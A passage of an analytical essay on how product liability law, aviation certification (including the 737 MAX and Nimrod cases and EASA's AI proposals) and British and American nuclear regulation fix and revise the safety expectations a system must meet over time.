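Courts that decide product liability cases have to settle whose expectations count and as of what date. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) treats a product as defective if it lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect", and requires the producer to compensate people for the resulting damage even if the producer was not at fault. A court takes all the circumstances into account, including how the producer presented the product, what use people could reasonably make of it and when the producer put it into circulation. A better product that comes out later does not in itself make the earlier one defective. The preamble adds that the standard is the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what any individual user expects.

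The English High Court applied this test in *A & Others v National Blood Authority* (2001), which the Infected Blood Inquiry has published. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products supplied after 1 March 1988. Nobody had identified the virus by that date, and no screening test was known until 1989. But specialists knew that some transfused blood carried an infection of this kind, and estimated the share in Britain at 1 to 3 per cent.

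Both sides agreed that the court decides what the public is entitled to expect, which may be more or less than the public actually expects, and that the court must apply the test as of the date the product went into circulation. With a wholly new product, the public may have no expectation. The two sides disagreed about whether people can be entitled to something that nobody could provide at that date. The blood authorities argued that the public could expect only that the authorities had taken all reasonably available precautions.

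Mr Justice Burton found for the claimants. Three days later, the health minister Lord Hunt summarised the judgment for the House of Lords (Hansard, 2001). By his account, the public were entitled to expect blood that was 100 per cent safe, and it was irrelevant that doctors knew of the risk or that nobody could have avoided it. BIICL, a British research institute for comparative law, infers that the public legitimately expected safe blood rather than tests or precautions. A diligent process may therefore not make up for an unsafe product.

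A later case clarified what the date governs. DePuy introduced its Pinnacle hip replacement system in the UK in 2002, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's press summary of the judgment, *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018). The claimants had received metal-on-metal versions and blamed them for reactions to metal debris that led to early repeat surgery. In the judgment, which The National Archives publish, Mrs Justice Andrews recorded the parties' agreement that a court must assess the safety people were entitled to expect when the producer first put the product on the market. But a court may use everything learned since then to decide whether the product met that level. Otherwise a claimant could never prove that a product was defective if its dangers emerged a year or two after launch.

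The standard is therefore fixed when the product is first sold, but later evidence can show whether the product met it. Suppose a court applied this approach to the shuttle and found that people were entitled to expect fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 encounters when its maker first sold it. The association's later demand for 1 in 10,000 would not make the shuttle defective. If accident records later showed that the true rate had always been 1 in 200, the shuttle would have been defective from the start, despite its 3,000 test runs without a failure. The maker might still escape liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

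The judges agree about the date but not about how to set the level. Andrews found Burton's approach circular and preferred that of another judge who had criticised it. She pointed out that every artificial hip wears out if the patient lives long enough, so a natural tendency to fail cannot be a defect. The British Orthopaedic Association's *High Court Rejects Claims on Metal on Metal (MoM) Implants* (2018) reports that she rejected the claims. An engineer could take a number from these judgments for blood, where it is zero, but would have to guess for most other products.

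### Products that stay under the maker's control

A maker can rewrite a vehicle's software years after selling it, which it can't do with a hip implant. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software. It replaces the 1985 directive on 9 December 2026 and covers products that reach the market from that day, while older products stay under the old rules. The new directive keeps the test of what safety a person is entitled to expect, alongside any safety that the law requires, and its main changes concern time.

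| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Date that a court takes into account | When the producer put the product into circulation | When the product reached the market or, if the maker kept control, when that control ended |
| Defect that arises later | Producer not liable | Maker liable if the cause is software, a related digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, within its control |
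| Defect that science could not reveal | Producer not liable if this was so at circulation | Maker not liable if this was still so during its period of control |
| Ability to learn after sale | Not listed | Listed among the circumstances |

A maker has control for these purposes if it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. If the shuttle's maker can update the braking software until 2036, a court will have to consider 2036 as well as the year of sale. It is uncertain whether the court would then hold the shuttle to the safety that people are entitled to expect in 2036, and no court has yet had to decide. The end of control is only one of several circumstances, and a newer version does not by itself make an older one defective. The preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, also gives rising safety standards as a reason for ending liability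 after ten years in most cases.

The preamble adds that when an AI system keeps learning and this changes it substantially, it counts as newly supplied at the moment of the change, with a new date and a new ten-year period. Makers have no general duty under the directive to issue updates, but they remain liable for harm caused by the lack of an update needed for safety. They are not liable if they supplied the update and the owner did not install it.

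The directive also deals with the recorded message. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Nor can it exclude its liability by contract. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, includes the "specific expectations" of end-users among the circumstances to be considered. The final directive instead refers to the "specific needs" of the group for whom the maker intends the product. This change supports the same reading, because a seller can lower people's expectations much more easily than their needs.

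This law has limits as a general model for trustworthiness. It compensates people for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but a privacy breach or discrimination does not trigger liability by itself. The assistant's matching criterion might matter in court if a wrong booking delayed someone's treatment, but the access criterion probably would not. Courts also rule only after somebody is harmed, so a maker has to estimate at launch what a judge will later say people were entitled to. Aviation authorities avoid that problem by writing dated rules before an aircraft enters service.

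It also matters who decides what the public is entitled to expect. Burton cited a German commentator's description of the judge as "an informed representative of the public at large". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that the EU equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk in its main AI law, and that citizens' actual trust may not follow. Their criticism has force, since a patient can fairly say that she has not accepted a risk just because an official accepted it on her behalf. But an authority that simply deferred to actual attitudes would set the standard too low if the public had learned to expect too little. Letting the people affected help to set the standard, through some procedure for reaching agreement, would meet part of the criticism. A judge is at least independent of the manufacturer. A hospital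 would lack that independence if it declared what its own patients were entitled to expect and then tested itself against the list.

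## How does aviation fix the expectations an aircraft must meet?

Passengers expect an airliner to reach its destination intact, but they can't negotiate the details with its manufacturer, so regulators write rules on their behalf for structures, engines, controls, cockpit warnings and much else. Regulators keep amending these rules, so before anyone can check a design, the manufacturer and the regulator have to settle which version of each rule applies. The resulting list is the design's certification basis. Once the manufacturer has shown that the design complies with it, the regulator issues a type certificate. The certificate supports a dated claim, which is a claim that a system met a stated list of expectations on a stated date.

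Safety cases play a smaller part in aviation. Air traffic control providers write them when they change equipment or procedures, British military aircraft need them, and some drone operators use them to get permission for flights outside the standard limits. These operations differ so much that general rules would miss a lot of what matters. General rules suit airliners better because airliners resemble one another more closely, and regulators have learned from decades of accidents what tends to go wrong with them. With rules, a manufacturer also knows what it will have to show regulators before it commits billions to a design. But if no rule covers a danger, perhaps nobody will ask about it.

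### From a rule to tested software

Some rules prescribe a particular feature or test, while others set a goal and require the manufacturer to argue that the design meets it, much as in an assurance case. Section 25.1309, the main US rule on airliner systems, requires failures with worse effects to be less likely. Under the guidance, a "catastrophic" failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft, should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A "major" failure, which might increase the crew's workload, can happen up to about once in 100,000 hours. The acceptance criterion therefore depends on how engineers classify the failure.

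Manufacturers generally develop aircraft systems according to ARP4754B, a 2023 industry standard. Under this standard, validation means making sure that requirements are correct and complete enough to meet the needs of customers, users, certification authorities and others. Engineers can validate a requirement by tracing it to its source, modelling it, trying it in a simulator or comparing it with a similar system in service. They also have to identify and check their assumptions, such as how quickly a pilot will react. They don't ask passengers how safe an aircraft must be, because the regulator's rules already set the required level of safety.

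The usual standard for software is DO-178C, from 2011. It has five levels of rigour, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for software that doesn't affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Programmers derive their tests from the requirements, and at level A the tests must also show that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's result by itself.

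All this verifies software against its requirements, so a program can meet all 71 objectives while correctly implementing a bad requirement. If engineers underestimate how severe a failure would be, the software gets less scrutiny, and no software test will reveal the mistake.

### Which year's rules apply?

A new design has to meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies for its type certificate. Most airliners, though, go through years of modifications and new versions. In the United States, the changed product rule, section 21.101 of the aviation regulations, determines which rules apply to these. eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the text in force in August 2026. Together with a companion section on new certificates, it works as follows:

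1. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, decides whether the change is so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete investigation of the aircraft. Such a "substantial" change needs a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft must meet current rules.
2. For any lesser change, the altered parts and all the areas they affect must meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied to make the change.
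3. The manufacturer may use an earlier version of a rule if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", that it does not affect the area in question, or that complying with the latest version would be impractical or would not add materially to safety.
4. The earlier version can't be older than the one in the existing certificate, or than certain rules that apply retroactively.
5. If a design feature is so unusual that current rules don't cover it adequately, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

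A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification. For example, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) classifies replacing a helicopter's main and tail rotors with two main rotors as substantial, changing the number of main rotor blades as significant, and adding a searchlight as not significant.

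An application to change an airliner lasts five years. If the FAA has not approved the change by then, the manufacturer must reapply or choose a later application date, and meet the rules in force on that date. The rules for a significant change can therefore be at most five years out of date at approval, unless an exception applies. This limit does not cover parts that the change does not affect.

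The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) explains that the aim is to apply the latest requirements as far as practicable, but the exceptions allow an old design to meet old expectations lawfully. If a manufacturer certified an airliner in 1985 and rearranges its seats and galleys in 2026, this is not normally a significant change, so even the new cabin may largely follow the 1985 rules. A competitor that designs an airliner from scratch in 2026 has to meet the 2026 rules throughout, even if the two aircraft leave their factories on the same day.

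There are good reasons to allow these exceptions. Forty years of safe flying is also evidence that a design is safe, and an owner who had to bring a whole aircraft up to date before improving one part might not improve it at all. But the exceptions also give manufacturers a financial reason to keep modifying an old design when a new one might be safer.

The latest version of a rule can lag years behind expert advice. In 2001 an advisory group recommended changes to the rule on system failures and to its guidance. In 2019 international reviewers were still urging the FAA to adopt the changes, and it did so in 2024. A manufacturer that applied in 2020 could therefore have met the rule then in force without meeting a standard that experts had agreed on 19 years earlier.

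### Reaching aircraft already in service

A type certificate does not expire, and aviation has no scheduled reassessment like the one nuclear plants undergo every ten years. New expectations reach in-service aircraft mainly in two other ways.

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to inspect, modify or restrict aircraft of a given type. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. *FAA Proposes Torque Inspection AD for 980 Airbus Helicopters* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a recent proposal to address a flaw in the coating of a part that secures a nut. The flaw could let one of the main rotor's controls disconnect.

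Retrofit rules raise the standard that existing aircraft must meet. In 1996 a fuel tank on TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people on board. In 2008 the FAA required changes to make fuel vapour in the tanks of many existing airliners less likely to ignite, and it gave airlines about nine years to fit the equipment. Part 26 of the regulations contains requirements like this for airliner designs. A manufacturer changing an airliner has to meet them even where the changed product rule would otherwise allow an older standard.

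An airworthiness directive usually responds to new evidence that an aircraft falls short of the safety it should already have had, whereas a retrofit rule requires more than the original certificate did. The English courts drew a similar distinction in the hip-implant case. The FAA can act on new evidence of a shortfall within days, but a retrofit rule may take years because the FAA has to consult on it, weigh its costs and give airlines time to comply.

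### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied in June 2012 to add the 737 MAX to a type certificate dating from 1967, and the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing's remedy included MCAS, software that automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from just one of the two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it.

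On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, an angle-of-attack reading was faulty and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine aviation authorities from outside the United States to review the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the certification basis combined versions of the rules dating from 1967 to 2012 with some later ones that Boeing chose to meet. About 40 regulations had exceptions. For cockpit alerts, the aircraft met some paragraphs of the latest rule but an older version of another paragraph. The public data sheet did not clearly state this, so an outsider would have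 struggled to tell which expectations the certificate covered.

The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule dealt poorly with cumulative changes and with interactions between systems. For example, the angle-of-attack sensors did not need a new assessment because Boeing had not changed them from the previous 737 and none of the changes affected them. But the sensors affected MCAS, which was new. The panel recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

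The assumptions about pilots were a separate problem. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigator, sets out four that Boeing used in assessing MCAS:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the increased forces on the controls.
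- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

On this basis Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. It tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not see the other warnings such a reading sets off.

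On the three real flights, the control columns shook to warn of a stall, and the crews received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The first Lion Air crew eventually switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely. The next crew, flying the same aircraft with the same fault, countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched the controls off and later on again, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

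Boeing changed the design of MCAS during certification. It first intended the system for high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to lower speeds, where MCAS moved the stabiliser further. The NTSB reports that Boeing then reassessed the hazard with pilots in a simulator and kept the same classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated all of its certification documents to reflect the change and had not adequately reviewed its design assumptions. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

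Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The directive came quickly, but it relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. When it let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required new software that compares both sensors.

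The 1967 certificate only partly explains the crashes. The panel found that Boeing had applied some newer rules on system integration and human factors only in part or not at all. But the assumption that pilots would act immediately came from FAA guidance current at the time of Boeing's assessment, so a manufacturer with a completely new design could have made it too. Updating the certification basis would have helped with the gaps in the rules Boeing applied, but correcting the assumption required checking it against how real crews respond to several alarms at once.

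### Reforming the changed product rule

In 2020 Congress ordered a review of how the FAA decides which rules a changed aircraft must meet. A working group of regulators from several countries made recommendations, and in April 2024 the FAA set up a committee, drawn largely from industry, to develop them.

In December 2024 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) made 14 recommendations. The most important concerns how much an aircraft can change before it needs a new type certificate. The committee wants the FAA to compare each new version with a fixed reference design, normally the original, so that a series of modest changes can together count as a substantial one. This addresses a weakness that the 737 MAX exposed. But the committee also wants to let manufacturers get a later version approved as an additional reference design, and exceed the limits in some cases if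 they can justify it. Both provisions could let an old certificate last longer.

The committee's addendum of July 2026 adds 28 recommendations, including a stricter method for finding the areas that a change affects. Engineers must treat an area as affected unless they can show that it isn't. For a rule about failures, they must also include every system that contributes to the failure. An unchanged sensor that feeds a new function would presumably now count as affected. In its first report, the committee had tried to limit this search for practical reasons, but it dropped the limit after the foreign and US regulators in the working group objected. A manufacturer can still ask for an exception, but only after identifying everything the change affects.

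The two groups still disagree about whether a new rule can make a change significant. The regulators argue that when a rule raises the intended level of safety, the assumptions behind an old certificate may no longer be valid. By this argument, if a manufacturer redesigns a wing after the rules on fuel tanks have become stricter, the FAA should consider those rules when deciding whether the new wing is a significant change. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wants the FAA to judge significance only by how far the aircraft has departed from its original design and assumptions.

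The committee gives several reasons. It found no past case in which a later rule alone had made a change significant. The regulation requires the FAA to consider related rule revisions, but the FAA's guidance forbids it to classify a change as significant because of a later rule's importance. Different authorities might judge that importance differently. One important new rule could also force a manufacturer to meet the latest version of every rule for the affected area, which might make a safety improvement too expensive to attempt. The committee would let the FAA apply a later rule on its own merits wherever the earlier version is inadequate.

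That safeguard would cover the clearest cases, and the committee is right that manufacturers need predictable decisions. But the FAA would have to find the old rule inadequate, and a rule can be adequate by the standards of its day yet fall well short of what people now expect. Under the regulators' approach, revising the rule would itself be a reason to re-examine the design. In August 2026 the regulation still required the FAA to consider related revisions.

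Sixteen of the committee's 23 voting members approved the July 2026 report as written, and six, including Boeing, approved it with comments or exceptions. The remaining member did not return a ballot. They voted on the report as a whole, so the tally does not show how much support the proposal on later rules had. All the voting members came from aerospace companies or their trade associations, so the result is weak evidence of what pilots or passengers would accept.

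In 2024 Congress told the FAA to propose a rule requiring public comment before the agency grants an exception because complying with a current requirement is impractical. The committee suggests posting these requests on an FAA website, but would let the FAA skip this step if comments seemed unlikely to add anything. The committee does not recommend the same for exceptions based on claims that a newer rule would add no material safety, though the public might want to dispute those claims too.

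The committee's examples also suggest that one lesson of the 737 MAX remains unsettled. The 2019 panel criticised the FAA's guidance for focusing on large structural changes and neglecting software and the role of the crew. The July 2026 report would list helicopter avionics and flight-deck software updates as "not significant", on the grounds that they generally create no new hazards for the aircraft as a whole. The example excludes updates that affect how the crew interacts with the aircraft. This would probably exclude MCAS, but only if someone recognised in advance that it could affect the crew.

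### A safety case that missed the fire

A safety case is an argument that the whole aircraft is safe, not just that each change meets a rule, but the loss of Nimrod XV230 shows that having one is not enough. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, traced the danger to three decisions made over about twenty years. The original design included a duct for very hot air, a later modification added another, and the permanent installation of in-flight refuelling introduced a new way for fuel to reach them. Fuel probably reached them this way on XV230, shortly after the aircraft had refuelled in the air.

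The safety case was prepared after all three changes, so it could have covered them together. BAE Systems, which manufactured the aircraft, prepared it with a Ministry of Defence team between 2001 and 2005, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review found that BAE Systems had presented its part as finished while about 40 per cent of the hazards remained open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. The ministry still accepted the case. According to the review, careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

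The Nimrod's 30 years of flying had encouraged people to assume it was safe. Manufacturers can likewise cite a design's service record as a reason not to apply a newer rule. Such a record is evidence, but it is weaker for rare combinations of events and for aircraft that have changed during service. Haddon-Cave wanted operators to write shorter "risk cases" largely themselves, so that people who knew the aircraft would look for what could go wrong.

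### EASA's proposals on AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is deciding what requirements aircraft and air traffic systems that use AI will have to meet. In November 2025 it published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA intends the rules to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

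Earlier versions of EASA's technical guidance covered AI that assists people or works under their oversight. A June 2026 draft extends the guidance to systems that may operate with little or no human intervention, and to AI that learns by trial and error.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes four themes of trustworthiness: evidence that the system works, explanations that people can use, a realistic role for humans, and ethics and societal acceptance. On safety, it treats the public's expectations as a minimum, since AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A manufacturer may need new kinds of evidence, for example that its training data represent the conditions the system will meet, but the required level of safety stays the same.

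EASA also wants authorities to ask how an operator will detect problems after deployment, including declining performance, changes in the incoming data, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour. Through such monitoring, an operator could notice that a landing aid works less well at a newly rebuilt airport, but would not notice that passengers had stopped accepting a landing aid whose performance was unchanged.

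Such a change could enter through the theme of ethics and societal acceptance, and EASA has begun to ask people for their views. About two-thirds of the aviation professionals it surveyed rejected at least one proposed use of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reports that the agency was preparing a survey to ask the general public how far they accept AI that gives recommendations or makes decisions, and whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment.

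An answer to the last question would be more useful than a general rating of trust, because EASA could turn it into a testable requirement. The agency says it will update its guidance in response to stakeholder feedback, which would affect systems still awaiting approval. For those already in service, EASA would probably have to impose a retrofit, or show that the lack of human control was unsafe and issue a directive.

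## How does nuclear regulation reopen a safety case when expectations move?

A nuclear reactor can run for 40 years or longer, and standards are bound to change in that time. In Britain, the operator must periodically compare its plant with current standards and make every improvement that is reasonably practicable. In the United States, the regulator usually has to justify any new demand on a plant it has already licensed. Both governments are now trying to relax some of their demands.

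### The operator's duty to keep the case current

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every British nuclear site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a commentary by barristers. ONR requires operators to have an adequate safety case and arrangements for periodically reviewing and reassessing it.

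Under ONR's guide to safety cases, the operator owns the case and ONR only assesses it. The operator may pay consultants to do the analysis, but must understand the assumptions and involve the people who run the plant. The guide reprints the Nimrod review's list of failings as a warning. Staff at the aircraft's home base did not know that its original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's offices, gave full access to it.

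Operators must update the safety case whenever they modify the plant, revise their analysis or find something unexpected during an inspection. These updates keep the case accurate about the plant. To keep it in line with what people expect of a plant, ONR relies on a standard of comparison that changes over time and a legal duty to keep reducing risk.

### Relevant good practice

The standard of comparison is relevant good practice, which ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* describes as the controls that normally reduce a risk far enough to satisfy the law in similar circumstances. "Good" here means good enough, not the best available. Its sources range from officially approved codes, which carry special weight in court, to unwritten industry practice. Operators may depart from good practice, but ONR does not usually accept less protection than good practice would give.

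ONR expects good practice to change as people learn more about hazards, invent new technology, pass new laws or stop accepting certain controls. Suppose a plant opened in 1995 with one backup cooling pump, which was normal then, and every comparable plant since 2015 has had two. The old plant now falls short of good practice, even though its pump works as well as it did in 1995.

A British nuclear operator has to compare its plant with modern practice even if the plant hasn't changed, whereas an airliner can keep its original rules until someone makes a significant change to it. The operator may still, for example, keep a single pump if it can show that adding another is not reasonably practicable.

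### ALARP and gross disproportion

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". People in the industry usually call this the duty to reduce risks to ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Its accepted meaning comes from a 1949 case about the death of a coal miner. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, quotes the ruling, under which an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

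An operator must therefore spend more on safety than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. How much more is unclear. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires the disproportion always to be gross but does not define "gross". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested that operators should spend up to three times the benefit to protect workers. For the public, he suggested about twice the benefit when the risk is low and about ten times when it is higher.

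The following example is purely illustrative. A second pump would cost £3 million and cut the chance of a certain accident from 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. The accident would do £1 billion worth of harm, counting deaths, clean-up and disruption. The pump therefore prevents an average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{20{,}000}-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)\times £1\ \text{billion} = £40{,}000$$

of harm a year. Ignoring discounting, the most that the operator would have to spend depends on how long the plant will run and on what counts as gross:

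| Years left to run | Harm prevented | Spending limit at 3 times | Spending limit at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £400,000 | £1.2 million | £4 million |
| 30 | £1.2 million | £3.6 million | £12 million |

If the limit on cost is three times the benefit, an operator with ten years left may refuse the pump, but has to buy one if it later decides to run the plant for 30 years. If the limit is ten times the benefit, it has to buy the pump in either case. Engineers can estimate the accident rates, but no measurement will tell them whether the multiplier should be three or ten. Someone has to choose it, as the hospital chose the failure rate for its shuttle.

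ONR treats such calculations as a supplement. It mainly wants operators to explain in words what more they could do and why they shouldn't do it. They can count profit lost while the plant is shut for the work, but they can't argue that they are unable to afford it. They also shouldn't use a calculation to reject relevant good practice unless their alternative is at least as good. Once two pumps have become good practice, an operator can't use the table alone to justify not fitting the second.

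### The periodic safety review

The licence condition on reviews does not specify an interval, but ONR expects one at least every ten years unless the operator can justify a longer gap. Its approach draws on SSG-25, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A periodic safety review goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator compares the plant with current national and international standards. It covers the design, the actual condition of the equipment, ageing, the analysis of faults, emergency plans and the organisation itself, including whether it still has enough skilled people.
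2. It records strengths and shortfalls. A shortfall is any place where its control of risk falls below what relevant good practice would achieve.
3. It ranks the shortfalls by their importance to safety and considers their combined effect.
4. It fixes each shortfall or justifies leaving it, using the ALARP test.
5. It judges whether the plant can run safely until the next review. If it can't make an adequate case for the whole period, it needs a case for the time being and a plan for shutting down by a definite date.

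An operator that discovers a serious danger has to act at once, without waiting for the review to finish.

A periodic review supports the claim that an organisation will, within a stated time, notice changed expectations and either meet them or withdraw the system. This can be called a process claim, and it can be checked against the organisation's record.

### Sizewell B's third review

Sizewell B, in Suffolk, is the only pressurised water reactor operating in Britain and began generating in 1995. ONR (2015) accepted the plant's second safety review and agreed that the plant could run safely until 2025. The operator, EDF, submitted the third review in January 2024. EDF found 42 shortfalls that mattered for safety and 295 minor ones, none of which it thought had to be fixed before ONR's decision. It concluded that the plant was safe to run until 2035.

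ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) was less favourable. ONR judged the review adequate in 12 of its 15 specialist assessments, including all those on engineering. It judged the review inadequate in the other three, which covered fault analysis, hazards inside the plant and hazards from outside it.

The dispute over fault analysis was about whether to judge it by past or modern standards. EDF argued that the safety case written for the plant's opening, about 30 years earlier, remained essentially fit for purpose, and that its earlier reviews had considered the standards of their time. The inspector replied that EDF had not shown how the analysis compared with modern standards. For instance, regulators now expect an operator to demonstrate that it has "practically eliminated" large or early releases of radioactivity. EDF gave reasons to think that the old case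 met the intent of this expectation, but had not reviewed the case against the modern standard.

EDF was in effect answering a question about the present with a claim from an earlier date. ONR was right to refuse it, but the refusal is not evidence that the reactor was dangerous. The inspector had examined the review, not the plant's safety case, and found no safety concern that needed prompt attention.

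ONR told EDF to resubmit two reports and sent an enforcement letter. ONR would not judge whether the plant was suitable for 2025 to 2035 until the new versions proved adequate, but it found no reason to shut the reactor down in the meantime. The plant's regular refuelling and maintenance shutdowns are a separate matter, and ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) recommended letting the reactor restart after that year's shutdown.

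This record gives mixed support for a process claim. The review exposed an analysis that nobody had properly compared with modern standards. But some safety-significant shortfalls from the second review were still wholly or partly unresolved ten years after ONR's decision on it, while ONR's guidance normally allows two. EDF replied that the remaining risk was lower than in 2015 and needed no immediate response. ONR had also found some of the same weaknesses in EDF's reviews of its other reactors, so the company had been slow to learn from them.

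EDF now wants to run Sizewell B until 2055. ONR's *Sizewell B 2055 lifetime extension* (2026) explains that EDF doesn't need ONR's formal permission to do this. It does need a valid safety case throughout, and ONR thinks its existing safety cases will probably have to be updated. A longer life also weakens any argument that an improvement would come too late to be worthwhile. ONR may accept that argument only when the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years.

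### The American backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, presumes against requiring changes to plants it has already approved. A backfit is a change to a plant, or to how it is run, that a new or reinterpreted NRC requirement makes necessary. The backfit rule, section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations, allows the commission to impose one only if it would substantially increase the protection of the public or of national security and the increase justifies the cost.

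The rule has exceptions. The NRC doesn't need this cost analysis to make a plant comply with its licence or with rules that already apply to it. It must also order any change necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, whatever the cost, and it may redefine what counts as adequate, which Congress never defined in numbers.

A British operator that doesn't want to install the £3 million pump has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the United States, the NRC would have to show that the benefit justified the cost, with no multiplier in the pump's favour. On the figures in the table, the NRC could not require the pump even at a plant with 30 years left, unless other considerations justified it or it was necessary for adequate protection.

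American plants also have no equivalent of the ten-yearly comparison with modern standards. An initial licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. The renewal safety review concentrates on ageing equipment and largely keeps the plant's existing requirements. The NRC handles everything else through day-to-day inspection and new rules.

This gives investors some certainty, and it makes the regulator produce evidence before requiring others to spend money. It also means nobody has to ask, on any fixed date, whether people today would accept a plant licensed in 1975.

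### The orders after Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 tested this arrangement. A tsunami knocked out the Japanese plant's power and cooling, and three reactors melted down. American plants were physically the same the next day, but the NRC now had reason to think that a single natural event could disable every reactor on a site. A year later it issued three orders:

- All operators had to prepare equipment and procedures for keeping reactors and spent fuel cool after an event worse than the plant was designed for.
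- Plants with reactors similar to those at Fukushima had to have reliable vents for relieving pressure in the containment, the structure that holds in radioactivity.
- Operators had to install dependable gauges to show the water level in spent-fuel pools.

The NRC treated the emergency equipment and the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh their cost. The gauges did not fit this exception as easily, and the commissioners exempted the order requiring them from the backfit rule. In 2013 they strengthened the vent order to require vents that would work even after a reactor core had melted. They justified this addition in the ordinary way, as a substantial improvement worth its cost.

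Later proposals were less successful. The NRC considered requiring filters or an equivalent to reduce the radioactivity that escapes through the vents. It dropped the idea in 2015, after its staff calculated that the risk to the public was already so low that the improvement would not be substantial. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to make the main 2012 requirements permanent. The majority removed the staff's draft requirement that every plant protect its emergency equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes, because they preferred to deal with those hazards plant by plant.

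The NRC could still respond to a catastrophe under the backfit rule because the commissioners could decide that adequate protection now required more. But less dramatic improvements had to pass a cost test, and they were harder to justify several years after the accident. In Britain, the operator would have had to justify not fitting the filters.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

Most of the standards in a periodic review come from engineers and regulators. The public's expectations enter the British system mainly through limits on tolerable risk. After the Sizewell B inquiry, its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. HSE did so in 1988 and revised them in 1992 after inviting comments.

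HSE divides risks into three regions. It treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable, and one below about 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these figures, people will tolerate a risk for some benefit if the operator keeps reducing it where reasonably practicable. ONR's assessment principles express the regions as nine pairs of numbers, each giving an upper level and a lower objective for a quantity such as annual radiation dose.

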